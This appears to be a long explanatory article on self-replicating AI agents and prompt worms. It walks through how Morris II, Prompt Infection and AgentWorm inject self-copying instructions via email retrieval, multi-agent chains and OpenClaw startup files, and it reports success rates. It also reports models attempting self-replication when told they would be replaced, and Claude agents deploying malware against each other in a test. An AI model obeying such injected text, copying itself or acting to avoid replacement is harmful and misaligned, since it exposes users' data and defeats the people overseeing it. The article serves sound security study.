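# Self-replicating AI agents and self-replicating prompts

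## What an AI agent is, what a worm is, and what can be copied

A self-replicating AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its actions and sets up working copies of itself on other machines. A self-replicating prompt is text that makes a language model copy that text into its output, where it has the same effect on the next model that reads it. Both are related to the computer worm, which has disrupted networks since the 1980s. Neither was practical until people began to connect language models to mailboxes, files and servers. Before that, a model's output had no further effect unless a person read it and acted on it.

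A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, takes in text and produces a continuation of it. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, a file of numbers, and anyone who has that file can run the model. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their weights private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets other programs send text to the model and receive its output. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models.

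### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, a programmer adds ordinary code, called the harness, which sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds the results back. The model and harness together make an agent. One of the first agents the general public could try was AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released on March 30, 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4.

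A user of AutoGPT typed in a name and a role for the agent, one main objective and up to five sub-goals. The objective might be to find the best headphones under $100 and save a list of them. The harness combined that objective, a list of available tools (web search, reading and writing files) and any notes from earlier steps into one text, and sent it to GPT-4. The model returned a plan with several subtasks and a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names a tool and its input, such as a web search for headphone reviews. The harness ran the search, added the results to the text and sent the longer text back. The model then chose the next step, perhaps opening one of the reviews, and the loop repeated until the model reported that the list was finished. If the user let the program run continuously, no one approved the individual steps. "AutoGPT-style agent" has come to mean an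 agent that is given one goal in plain words, sets its own subtasks and works without a person approving each step.

The model only produced text, and the harness turned some of that text into actions on the internet and the disk. An agent is therefore a set of files, namely the model's weights and the harness (the loop, tools, instructions and stored notes). Any person or program with the right access can copy any of these files.

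AutoGPT worked poorly. It repeated subtasks it had already finished, partly because older steps dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Mistakes compounded because the agent relied mostly on its own output. Each turn of the loop also cost at least $0.03 per thousand tokens (about 750 words) of input and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output. ChaosGPT, a version that one user told to destroy humanity, did little more than search the web and tweet.

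Agents have changed a lot since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff pasted short snippets from chatbots from 2023 to 2025, and that from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files. The length of the tasks that agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, according to figures from the evaluation group METR cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade, 2026). Programmers can also now download a ready-made harness that gives the model a full command line, with a setting that skips human approval of each command. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay from early 2026, describes how OpenClaw, an open-source framework that attracted wide interest from late January 2026, keeps everything that distinguishes one agent from another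 in a few text files. A current agent can log in to a server, install software there and start a second program, which are most of the skills that copying requires.

### When a model takes data for instructions

Agents often read text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a document, and the model that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to an outside address. The assistant writes the summary and also forwards the mailbox.

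The cause is that the harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into one long text, and the model computes its continuation from all of it. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the user's words more weight than words inside a document. But the markers are just more input, and training only makes a model likely to respect the difference, whereas security would require it to do so every time. Markers also don't help when the assistant should do what a document asks, as it often must to be useful. An employee who tells her assistant to deal with Sam's email wants it to follow Sam's instructions, within limits that she has not spelled out.

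Elgan's article on IBM's website, *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, likens self-replicating prompts to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. The attacks are similar, but SQL injection is easier to prevent. Programmers can send the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the entry never runs as a command. Language models have no dependable way to receive instructions separately from other text. In 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to a demonstration of a self-replicating prompt by pointing to "user input that hasn’t been checked or filtered", according to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*. Filters catch some attacks, but an attacker can phrase the same instruction in any number of ways, and the filter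 has to distinguish each version from ordinary correspondence.

Many assistants also store past documents and use retrieval-augmented generation to give the model the ones that match a request. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes the parts of this technique. An embedding algorithm turns each document into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system also turns each request into a vector and scores the stored documents by their similarity to it. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The model then receives the request together with the best-scoring documents. For example, an assistant drafting a reply about an invoice receives earlier emails about invoices.

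An attacker can inject text into this store. If the assistant files incoming mail automatically, one message is enough, and the recipient does not have to click on anything. The text may take effect weeks later, when some other request happens to match it.

### Viruses and worms

*The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) distinguishes worms from viruses. A worm is a program that can run independently, consumes its host's resources to sustain itself, and "can propagate a complete working version of itself on to other machines". A virus is a piece of code that cannot run independently and inserts itself into a host, such as an operating system, to spread.

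The memo looked back at an outbreak of the year before. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that broke into machines through flaws in utility programs on certain versions of Unix. It copied itself onto each machine and started again from there. According to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*, the program spread to thousands of machines and disrupted internet connections for many days. IT Brew's *AI worms demonstrate ‘new kind of cyberattack’* (2024) puts its reach at about 6,000 of 60,000 networked devices. The Morris worm had no payload, which is the harmful part of a worm as distinct from the part that spreads it. It stole and deleted nothing, but the load of so many running copies caused damage.

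WannaCry, in 2017, carried a payload that encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, recall that it hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months. They note that some worms carry several exploits, but a worm's author fixes the list before release, so defenders have been able to stop it by patching the flaws on that list. An adaptive worm uses a language model to choose its way into each machine, so it can look for another route when defenders patch one flaw.

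With both WannaCry and an adaptive worm, though, each machine after the first costs the attacker almost nothing to infect.

### Three things that can copy themselves

The smallest replicator is a prompt. Cohen and colleagues, whose Morris II spread among email assistants in a laboratory, break it into three pieces: text that gets the model past its usual refusals, an instruction to reproduce the input, and an instruction that serves as the payload. Write *s* for the three together, *G* for the model and ‖ for joining texts end to end. Slightly simplified, their condition for replication is

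*G*(*a*₁ ‖ *s* ‖ *b*₁) → *a*₂ ‖ *s* ‖ *p* ‖ *b*₂

where the *a*'s and *b*'s are any ordinary text and *p* is what the payload produced, say a list of private details from the mailbox. The surrounding text changes from message to message and *p* changes from victim to victim. Only *s* has to come through, so that the output, once another model reads it, yields *s* again. By Reynolds's definitions this is nearer to a virus than to a worm, because the text does nothing until somebody's assistant processes it. Its inventors and the press call it a worm all the same.

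The API-based replicator is next in size. It is a copied harness that keeps calling a model hosted by a company, using paid or stolen credentials. *Personality self-replicators* gives a harmless example. Alice tells her OpenClaw agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to create a server, downloads the OpenClaw code, copies over the text files that define its personality and starts the new instance. The personality files total about 50 KB. The model's weights are not copied, because both instances send their requests to the same company's servers. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the weights total 1 TB. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, uploading even 1 MB of text files takes about a second, while uploading 1 TB would take more than nine days.

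A weight-based replicator copies the weights along with the harness and runs the model on the new machine. It has to find a machine with suitable hardware, move a very large file there and start an inference server, the software that loads a model and answers requests to it. In their experiments, Air and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which takes up about 119 GB of disk space, on two high-end graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. Smaller models in the same family ran on one.

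| Kind | What it needs on the new machine | Who pays for the computing | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating prompt | An assistant that already reads outside text and whose output reaches other assistants; nothing to install | Whoever runs the affected assistants | The operator of each assistant, or the company that hosts the model behind it |
| API-based replicator | Room for a small program and its text files, an internet connection, working credentials for a hosted model | The account holder, willing or robbed, or the agent out of money it has raised | The company that hosts the model; also the company that rents out the server |
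| Weight-based replicator | Graphics processors with enough memory, disk space for the weights, an inference server | The owner of the machine | Whoever controls that machine, one machine at a time |

An agent that copies less of itself depends more on others, who can cut it off. An API-based replicator needs a model provider, a server and usually a source of money. *Personality self-replicators* counts each of these as a point where people could stop it, along with security flaws in the agent framework. The essay notes, however, that such an agent can change providers. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a version that steals people's logins to commercial AI services and leaves them with the bill.

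A weight-based replicator does not depend on a company to provide its model. Guan and colleagues stress that theirs did not use a company's API, which the company could have monitored or revoked. Anthropic wrote of its own tests in October 2026 that "there's no centralized point to shut off", as quoted in The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). But a weight-based replicator needs suitable graphics processors, and Air and colleagues concede that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have them. They think that finding suitable servers that are also open to attack is probably the main bottleneck outside a laboratory.

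A worm can combine API-based and weight-based replication. In Guan and colleagues' worm, infected machines too weak to run a model carry only the harness and send their requests to an infected machine with a graphics processor. Each weak machine works much like an API-based replicator, except that another victim hosts the model. The worm as a whole counts as a weight-based replicator because it also copies the weights, and no outside company can shut off the model.

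### What counts as a copy

Reynolds's "complete working version" applies fairly well to agents. A copy of an agent is a new instance that has the parts that made the original do what it did, keeps running if somebody deletes the original, and can make another copy. The copy need not be identical. The replicas that Air and colleagues examined differed in their folder layouts, start-up scripts and configuration files. In some runs, the agent downloaded the same weights file from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of transferring it from the original machine. The result is still a copy because the same model ends up running, although Hugging Face could have prevented it.

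People disagree about what else self-replication requires. Air and colleagues count a run as a success once the new model answers requests. Their separate, stricter criterion requires the replica to go on to attack the next machine. METR's threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation" is stricter still, since it also concerns whether an agent can obtain resources and cope with new obstacles. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* discusses an earlier experiment in which a system copied its weights and harness and adapted its strategy when it hit errors, and acknowledges that this did not technically meet METR's threshold. Much of this disagreement would go away if people specified whether they were asking if an agent can produce a running copy or if that copy could survive for a month while people tried to remove it.

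Helper agents are a harder case for the definition. Many agents start them. A coding agent, for example, may have a second instance of the same model test a program, to keep its own context window free. In the experiments of Air and colleagues, the agent that broke into a machine handed the copying work to a helper for the same reason. Starting such a helper is not self-replication, even though it has the same weights and harness as its parent, because it has one narrow job, runs on the parent's machine, and stops when the task ends. But the helper then installed a copy of the agent on the target machine, and that was self-replication. An agent replicates itself when it gives a new instance its own full instructions and somewhere to run that does not depend on the parent. BobClaw did this harmlessly, on Alice's orders.

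Suppose a conventional worm calls a language model once, to write a convincing email for the next victim. The worm is self-replicating software but not a self-replicating agent, because the model doesn't choose where the worm goes or how it gets in, and it receives no information about what happens afterwards. If the call is blocked, the worm can send a stock email and carry on. If the model instead chooses the method at every machine and receives the outcome of each attempt, the program has a loop and is an agent. Commenting on the Palisade experiments in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". That seems a fair description, but the planner is important because with it the worm is not limited to a fixed list of exploits.

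An agent can also release a worm without copying itself. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports on an Anthropic test that gave three instances of Claude, each on its own virtual machine, conflicting assignments for rewriting one shared program in another programming language. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Only the malware replicated, so the test provides some evidence about what agents will do in a conflict but none about whether Claude would copy itself.

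The hardest case to classify is a large model that installs a different, smaller one. Air and colleagues also ran their test with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These models could not copy their own weights, which sit on their makers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from files that the researchers had placed on the starting machine. Neither Claude nor GPT replicated. If the account that pays for Claude were cancelled, no Claude would be left on the machine it broke into. Such runs measure how well a strong model can break in and set up an inference server, and Air and colleagues present them as an upper estimate of what open-weight models will achieve as they approach the current frontier. If the newly installed Qwen then installs itself on a third machine, Qwen is a replicator, and Claude has the role that a worm's human author used to have.

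By contrast, an API-based replicator copies its harness, including its goal and memory, and can call a different model without losing either. A copy of BobClaw that runs on a cheaper model is still a copy of BobClaw, though probably a less competent one. Anyone who claims that "the AI copied itself" therefore has to specify whether it copied the weights, the harness or both.

### Capability and propensity

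Claude installed Qwen because the researchers' prompt told it to. Results like this show a system's capability (what it can do when instructed), not its propensity (what it tends to do unasked). Air and colleagues make the same distinction and state that they measured only capability. They split capability into breaking into the target and copying the prompt, weights and harness onto it.

A model's ability to replicate itself and its tendency to do so can change separately. Air and colleagues write that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw success on its self-replication evaluations rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but reported no spontaneous attempts. A model may also refuse a task it could do. The Qwen models in the Palisade experiments often declined to break into a machine, and Air and colleagues leave those runs out of their main success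 rates. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but it means the rates don't measure how likely a model is to comply when asked.

Self-replication can be neither instructed nor fully spontaneous. Without asking a model to copy itself, researchers can create a situation in which copying is the obvious solution, for instance by telling the model that its operators are about to replace it. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models attempted self-replication when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. This is evidence of the models' propensity to self-replicate under those conditions, and the percentage means little without them.

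*Personality self-replicators* proposes measuring these things separately. One set of tests would check whether an agent, given a suitable hosting service, can open an account, fund it and get itself running there, and whether it can then stay running for a week. Others would measure how often agents with a range of personalities do any of this of their own accord, and whether they make further copies once the first is safe. An agent could do well on survival and still have no tendency to spread.

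How much propensity matters depends on who starts the process. A person who builds a worm instructs it to spread, so capability is enough, and if the model has open weights, that person can also train away its refusals. An agent that escapes its operators on its own initiative needs both capability and propensity. A self-replicating prompt is only text and has no propensity, but one can measure how often a given model reproduces the prompt after reading it.

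## Prompts that copy themselves from one AI assistant to the next

For a prompt to spread between AI assistants, the model that reads it has to repeat it, the output has to reach another model, and that second model has to treat the text as instructions. A model's training mostly determines whether it obeys and repeats the text, while the application around it determines whether the output reaches another model. A chatbot whose answers appear only on one person's screen can obey and repeat the prompt without spreading it.

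In Morris II, a 2024 demonstration, email assistants infect one another with a self-copying prompt through the messages their users exchange. In Prompt Infection, from the same year, the agents inside a single application infect one another. In both cases the models are following an attacker's instruction to copy the text, so neither demonstration shows that a model would write such text unasked.

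### One infection in Morris II

In January 2025, Cohen and colleagues published a revised version of their paper on Morris II. In that version, the worm spreads through assistants that store past mail and retrieve some of it for each new task. Suppose an attacker emails Maria, who works at an energy company. The email begins with a few ordinary sentences about the company, followed by the self-replicating prompt. Maria's assistant converts the message into a vector and stores it with her other mail. Maria sees no sign of this and may never open the email.

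A few days later, David emails Maria about a contract, and she asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant compares David's message with the stored mail and passes the closest matches to the model. If the attacker's email is among them, the model receives the instructions in it. The model writes a normal reply to David, adds a full copy of the prompt, and ends with a list of private details from the other emails. Maria sends the reply, and David's assistant files it. The next time David's assistant retrieves that message for a draft, his private details go to someone else, along with another copy of the prompt.

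The same thing can happen when Maria asks her assistant to write a new email from a subject or to expand a short draft. Cohen and colleagues print one output that starts with a brief answer about a gas price and, further down, lists an employee's personnel number, her work phone number and the names of payroll contacts.

The attacker never receives any of this data. The prompt changes an email's contents, but the application sets the recipient, so Maria's data goes to David. Cohen and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing people by exposing their information to others on the network. An attacker who wanted the data for extortion would need a different design.

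The researchers call Morris II a zero-click worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that although the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, the application still has to store, retrieve and process the message automatically. If the assistant only drafts replies, a user also has to send them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the copied prompt and the stolen data are visible in the draft. Attackers can hide the prompt from a human reader, but the private details would still be visible. The worm can therefore spread only if users send drafts without reading them or assistants reply on their own.

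### How well Morris II worked

The researchers built their assistant from the code in a published tutorial. They used emails from Enron, the energy company whose internal correspondence became public after it collapsed. They picked 20 employees at random and gave each a mailbox of 50 sent and 50 received emails, for a total of 2,000. Most of the tests used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

They counted a copy as successful only if it reproduced the worm's text exactly. This probably undercounts working copies, since a slightly altered prompt may still work. Their standard for data theft was looser, requiring only one private item in the output.

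Cohen and colleagues then placed the worm in each mailbox and had the assistant write 1,000 replies, 1,000 expanded drafts and 1,000 new emails from a subject line. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails per task, retrieval, copying and theft all succeeded in around 20% of the replies and expanded drafts. They infer that the worm would reach a new assistant about once every five emails. The worm succeeded less often in new emails, because it opened with a paragraph about Enron and the subject lines didn't contain the company's name.

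The researchers tested retrieval, the weak step, separately by varying the opening of the worm email and the embedding algorithm, which converts emails into vectors.

| Opening of the worm email | Embedding algorithm | Share of the mailbox retrieved | How often that share included the worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia paragraph about Enron | Google Text-Embedding-004 | 70% | 77.1% |
| Congratulations to a colleague | Google Text-Embedding-004 | 70% | 19.5% |
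| Encyclopedia paragraph about Enron | Google Text-Embedding-004 | 60% | 57.1% |
| Encyclopedia paragraph about Enron | GTE-base | 60% | 34.7% |
| Encyclopedia paragraph about Enron | GTE-large | 60% | 34.0% |
| Encyclopedia paragraph about Enron | GTE-small | 60% | 19.9% |

Cohen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can target an organisation more easily by naming it in the email. That seems right, but even with the best opening and algorithm, the assistant retrieved the worm only about as often as it would a random email, and with the other combinations much less often. An assistant that picked 70% of a mailbox at random would include the worm 70% of the time. The 20% success rate in the main test is also roughly what random retrieval of 20 emails out of 100 would produce if the model then obeyed every time.

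An assistant that retrieves only a few documents would be harder to infect this way, but an attacker can tune malicious text so that it is retrieved. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this on 11 standard document collections, mostly retrieving the top five results. Malicious text without special preparation never came up for natural queries, but with an added prefix of as few as ten tokens, tuned to the expected query, it came up nearly every time. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per query. In one test, a single email prepared this way got a system running GPT-4o to leak SSH keys, which are login credentials for servers, in over 80% of trials.

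This removes much of the retrieval problem for an attacker with one target. For a worm, the prefix must also suit the requests of people several hops away, and each model must copy the prefix along with the rest of the prompt.

### How far the copies travelled

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the prompt survives repeated copying. They arranged the 20 employees in a random order and had the model write an email for the first employee with the worm in the model's context. They then put the output into the context for the next employee, and so on down the list. They repeated this with 50 random orders. Retrieval could not fail in this test because they inserted the worm by hand at each hop.

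Copying and theft together succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model received at once. The rate also depended on the model. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100% for the whole chain, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. A loss of about 2% per hop would produce that 64%, because a mistake in one copy passes to every later copy.

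Poor retrieval therefore mostly slows the worm down, because an email that an assistant doesn't retrieve today stays in the mailbox and may be retrieved tomorrow. Poor copying limits how far the worm spreads, since a garbled copy doesn't get repaired later.

The stolen data was not very reliable. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, the researchers changed the prompt to ask only for email addresses. They scored the results with F1, which combines completeness and correctness and equals 1 when both are perfect. The score was 0.78 when the model received 10 emails and 0.58 when it received 100. Between 26% and 37% of the addresses were wrong, often because the model made them up from people's names. An assistant that retrieves more mail is more likely to pick up the worm, but the data it leaks is less reliable.

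Cohen and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 at CCS, a computer security conference. In it, they call the attack RAGworm and report that each infected assistant infects 20 more within the first one to three days. If one in five emails succeeds, infecting 20 assistants would take about 100 emails, all to people who use a similar assistant that isn't yet infected. Some office workers send and receive that many emails in three days, but few write to that many different people.

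### The image version

The first edition of the paper, from March 2024, included a second attack. The revised edition leaves it out and lists attacks through images and other non-text inputs as future work. Cohen and colleagues hid a prompt in an image attached to an email. The target was an email application that automatically sent incoming messages to LLaVA, an open-weight model that accepts images as well as text, and used the model's output to decide what to do next. The hidden prompt made the model produce output that caused the application to forward the email, including the image, to new recipients. The image was also the payload, since it could carry spam or propaganda.

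The researchers call the text version passive because an infected mailbox does nothing until a later task retrieves the worm. They call the image version active because processing the infected email immediately spreads the worm. The image version requires an application that lets the model's output determine the next action, which is a special assumption for an email program but true of any agent by definition. In the same year, Gu and others published Agent Smith, an attack that also spread through an image, among simulated agents.

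### Prompts that spread inside one system

Many applications divide a task among several agents. For example, one reads a document, another plans, and a third writes. Usually only some of them handle text from outside, but *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that the others are also vulnerable. Each agent receives the output of earlier agents, so a prompt that makes the first agent repeat it can reach all of them.

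Their prompt resembles the one in Morris II, with two additions. It assigns different jobs to agents with different tools, and it carries a note that each agent can add to. In their example of data theft, an agent that reads web pages picks up the prompt and repeats it. The agent in charge of the database then adds internal records to the note and repeats the whole text. Finally, an agent that can run code sends the note to the attacker, a step that Morris II did not include. The agent that reads web pages has no access to the records, but the prompt combines the permissions of all three agents.

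When the attacker wants to show the user a scam or a malicious link, the last agent leaves the prompt out of its output, so the user sees only an ordinary-looking answer.

Lee and Tiwari describe the uninfected system as a chain of functions, *f*₁ ∘ *f*₂ ∘ … ∘ *f*ₙ(*x*), where *x* is the input and each agent performs a different function. After infection, every agent performs the same function, so the chain becomes a single function applied *n* times to the input and the accumulated note.

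They tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 120 user requests involving emails, PDFs and web pages. They paired each request with three kinds of attack (scams, malware links and manipulated content), for 360 combinations. They tested data theft separately, using invented personal records. For comparison, they also used a prompt that told the first agent to pass an order to the second but did not ask for further copies.

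The results depended on which messages each agent could see:

- When every agent saw the full history, copying helped only somewhat against GPT-4o. The self-replicating prompt had a success rate about 14% higher than the simple one for scams, malware links and manipulated content. Against GPT-3.5 it was 209% more effective.
- Data theft was an exception. Copying helped in a chain of three agents, but in longer chains the simple prompt did about 8% better on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying gave each agent one more task to get wrong.
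- When agents saw only part of the history, the self-replicating prompt succeeded about 20% less often, since one agent that failed to pass it on was enough to stop it. But the simple prompt rarely got past the second agent at all.

Restricting what agents can see is therefore a partial defence, and it is also the situation in which an attacker most needs self-replication.

GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 overall, although it was better at recognising the attack. Lee and Tiwari found that when self-replicating attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the malicious prompt in 66% of cases, compared with only 9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 more often took no action or made some other error. It was safer largely because it was worse at following complicated instructions, and that kind of safety does not last as models improve.

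### The simulated town

Lee and Tiwari also placed between 10 and 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town, where random pairs held a short conversation each turn. They infected one agent by overwriting its instructions and let the prompt spread. On average, it reached every agent after 4.7 turns in a town of 10, 6.3 turns in a town of 20, and about 11 turns in a town of 50. Each agent talks to only one other per turn, so the number of infected agents can at most double each turn. Growth slows once most infected agents are talking to others that already have the prompt.

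Here too, the prompt could spread only if agents retrieved it from memory. Each agent could recall three memories at a time, which the system selected by relevance, recency and importance. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the basic infection prompt an average rating of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added an instruction aimed at the rating model, the average rose to 10 and the prompt spread through the whole town. As a defence, they propose labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it, but this did little on its own.

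### The comparison with SQL injection and buffer overflow

In the first edition of their paper, Cohen and colleagues compare self-replicating prompts with SQL injection and buffer overflow, two older attacks in which a computer treats data as code. In a buffer overflow, the attacker sends a program more input than it has reserved memory for, and the excess spills into memory that the computer reads instructions from. Cohen and colleagues describe an ordinary prompt as code that makes a model output data, and a self-replicating prompt as code that makes a model output more code.

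The comparison is right about the cause: text from a stranger ends up with the authority of the program's owner. It is less helpful about what counts as code. A database's grammar determines whether a string is a command, but the same English sentence can be a fact to report or an instruction to carry out, depending on the task, so a model's output only becomes "code" if the next model acts on it.

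Developers have tried to make language models keep instructions separate from data, as databases do. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes structured queries, which are meant to put the two in separate channels. Models then confuse data with instructions less often, but they still follow some malicious instructions.

The older attacks are also more predictable. A SQL injection that works on one website will generally work on any other that runs the same flawed code, until programmers fix the flaw. A self-replicating prompt works only some of the time, and better training makes it work less often but may not stop it entirely. As a result, an attacker's worm may die out by chance, and a defender can't tell whether the problem is gone.

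Finally, SQL injection and buffer overflows only let an attacker into a system. To build a worm with them, the attacker still has to write the code that copies it. A prompt needs just one more instruction to copy itself, because its full text is already in the model's input and models are good at repeating text.

### Whether it would work on newer systems

All these experiments used applications that the researchers built themselves, with models from 2023 and 2024. In the first Morris II tests, the researchers ran the assistants on virtual machines on their own laptops, partly to avoid releasing a worm. *AgentWorm* (2026), which attacks a widely used agent framework, criticises the Morris II assistants as simplified and dependent on strong assumptions. A commercial assistant would probably have filters that the tutorial code lacked.

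There is some evidence from real products. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) reports an attack on Google's Gemini assistant. The researchers sent an email with a malicious subject line to a Gmail account, and the assistant opened a web address containing the subject of another email, which revealed that subject to the attacker. They describe, only as a possibility, a worm that uses the same method to collect a victim's contacts and write to them. Such a worm would choose its own recipients and send data back to the attacker, neither of which Morris II can do. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) mentions AgentHopper, a demonstration that spreads among AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

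Few papers have directly retested the Morris II or Prompt Infection attacks. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (Marinelli, 2025) tested the Morris II prompt on Falcon3, an open-weight model from December 2024, and found that it still worked. The paper gives no success rate, so the result shows only that one later model was vulnerable. Nobody seems to have published success rates for either original attack on the leading models of 2026.

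Several groups have measured ordinary prompt injection on recent models, which covers whether a model obeys the text but not whether it repeats it:

- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition with 464 participants and over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. An attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it.
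- *INFUSE* (2026) gives an average of 19.6% across a range of models. GPT-5 was at 26.3%, the newer GPT-5.4 at 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano at 8.4%, so neither newer nor larger models are reliably safer.
- *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, which is closer to the Prompt Infection set-up. The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and 4.2% after the researchers added four defences.

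These rates are well below those in the Morris II chains, where the models almost always obeyed the prompt. But they probably understate the danger from a worm, because they average over every attempt in the competition, including clumsy ones, while a worm's author would pick the prompt that worked best in testing. Attacks that beat the most resistant models in the competition also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

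A low success rate may also be enough for an outbreak if many agents read each message. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculate from published injection rates that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even if all ten ran the most resistant model in the benchmark the paper uses. That requires each reader to become infected at least 10% of the time. At the competition's lowest rate of 0.5%, the channel would need 200 readers, which is large but not unusual for a mailing list. Both figures assume that every agent that obeys the prompt also passes on a working copy, which the injection benchmarks don't test.

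## Prompts that spread among agents with lasting memory and tools

In Morris II, the infected email stayed in a mailbox until the assistant happened to retrieve it, and it could then only change the wording of another email. Injected text can do much more in an agent that runs for months on its owner's computer. Such an agent keeps files of instructions and notes, loads some of them at the start of every session, runs commands and posts messages. If injected text gets into one of the files loaded at startup, it survives restarts, and the model reads it every session without depending on a retrieval step. The model can then act on the text with any tool the agent has.

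In all the experiments below, the agents copied the text because an attacker's instructions told them to, not unasked.

### OpenClaw as a test platform

Much of this research uses OpenClaw, the open-source framework that BobClaw ran on in the earlier example. A user installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model and to messaging apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and gives it tasks by chat. It can run commands, control a browser and edit files. *AgentWorm* cites the project's telemetry showing more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026.

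A handful of text files govern each agent. SOUL.md describes its personality and limits. AGENTS.md holds its working rules, including what to do at the start of each session. Memory files hold what it has learned. Users can also add skills, which are packages of instructions for particular jobs, from a public marketplace called ClawHub. ClawHub scans new skills for malware but doesn't require anyone to review them.

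OpenClaw loads these files into the system prompt without checking who last changed them. The system prompt is the opening part of the model's input, which models learn to treat as standing instructions. The agent can edit the files, so when its owner says "check my calendar every morning from now on", it can add a line to AGENTS.md. Under the default settings, it makes such edits without asking for approval, and a stranger in a group chat can request one too.

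*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, by Mingming Zha and XiaoFeng Wang, points out that this design may be reasonable as long as every message comes from one trusted owner. But owners put their agents in group channels, where the agents read messages from people and other agents that nobody has vetted.

### How AgentWorm infects an agent

Zhang, Wei and colleagues published their attack in March 2026 as ClawWorm and later renamed it AgentWorm. The attacker needs only an ordinary account in a chat with OpenClaw agents.

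The first version includes a log of one infection. Alice, an agent that already carried the worm, welcomed a new agent called Bob and told it to add several steps to its AGENTS.md to finish setting up. Bob classified the request as routine administration, made the edit, ran the payload and reported back within 55 seconds of Alice's message. When a third agent, Carol, joined the chat, Bob welcomed it with the same steps. The instruction to do this was now in Bob's AGENTS.md, so the attacker sent Bob no further command.

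The worm adds itself to the start-up list in that file, so the payload runs whenever a session begins. It also adds a rule there for group chats, which makes the agent attach the worm to its ordinary replies.

Zhang and colleagues tested three routes from one agent to the next:

- **Web page.** The infected agent posts a link, and the victim fetches the page and copies its contents into AGENTS.md.
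- **Skill.** The infected agent recommends a skill on ClawHub, and the skill's set-up instructions add the worm.
- **Direct message.** The infected agent sends the full text. It then asks the victim to paste back the edited file, compares it with the original word by word and sends corrections.

The researchers combined each route with three payloads. One collected details about the host computer, and another wasted its processing time and the owner's paid model usage. The third fetched new instructions from the attacker's web address at every startup, so the attacker could change the harm later without infecting anyone again.

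### How often AgentWorm succeeded

A trial counted as a success only if the worm was in the victim's AGENTS.md, the payload ran after a restart, and the victim then included the worm in its reply to a routine message in a new chat. The first version reports 1,800 trials on four models, all from Chinese developers:

| Route | MiniMax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
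| Web page | 66% | 73% | 39% | 37% | 54% |
| Skill | 91% | 89% | 90% | 53% | 81% |
| Direct message | 96% | 71% | 39% | 31% | 59% |
| All routes | 84% | 78% | 56% | 40% | 64.5% |

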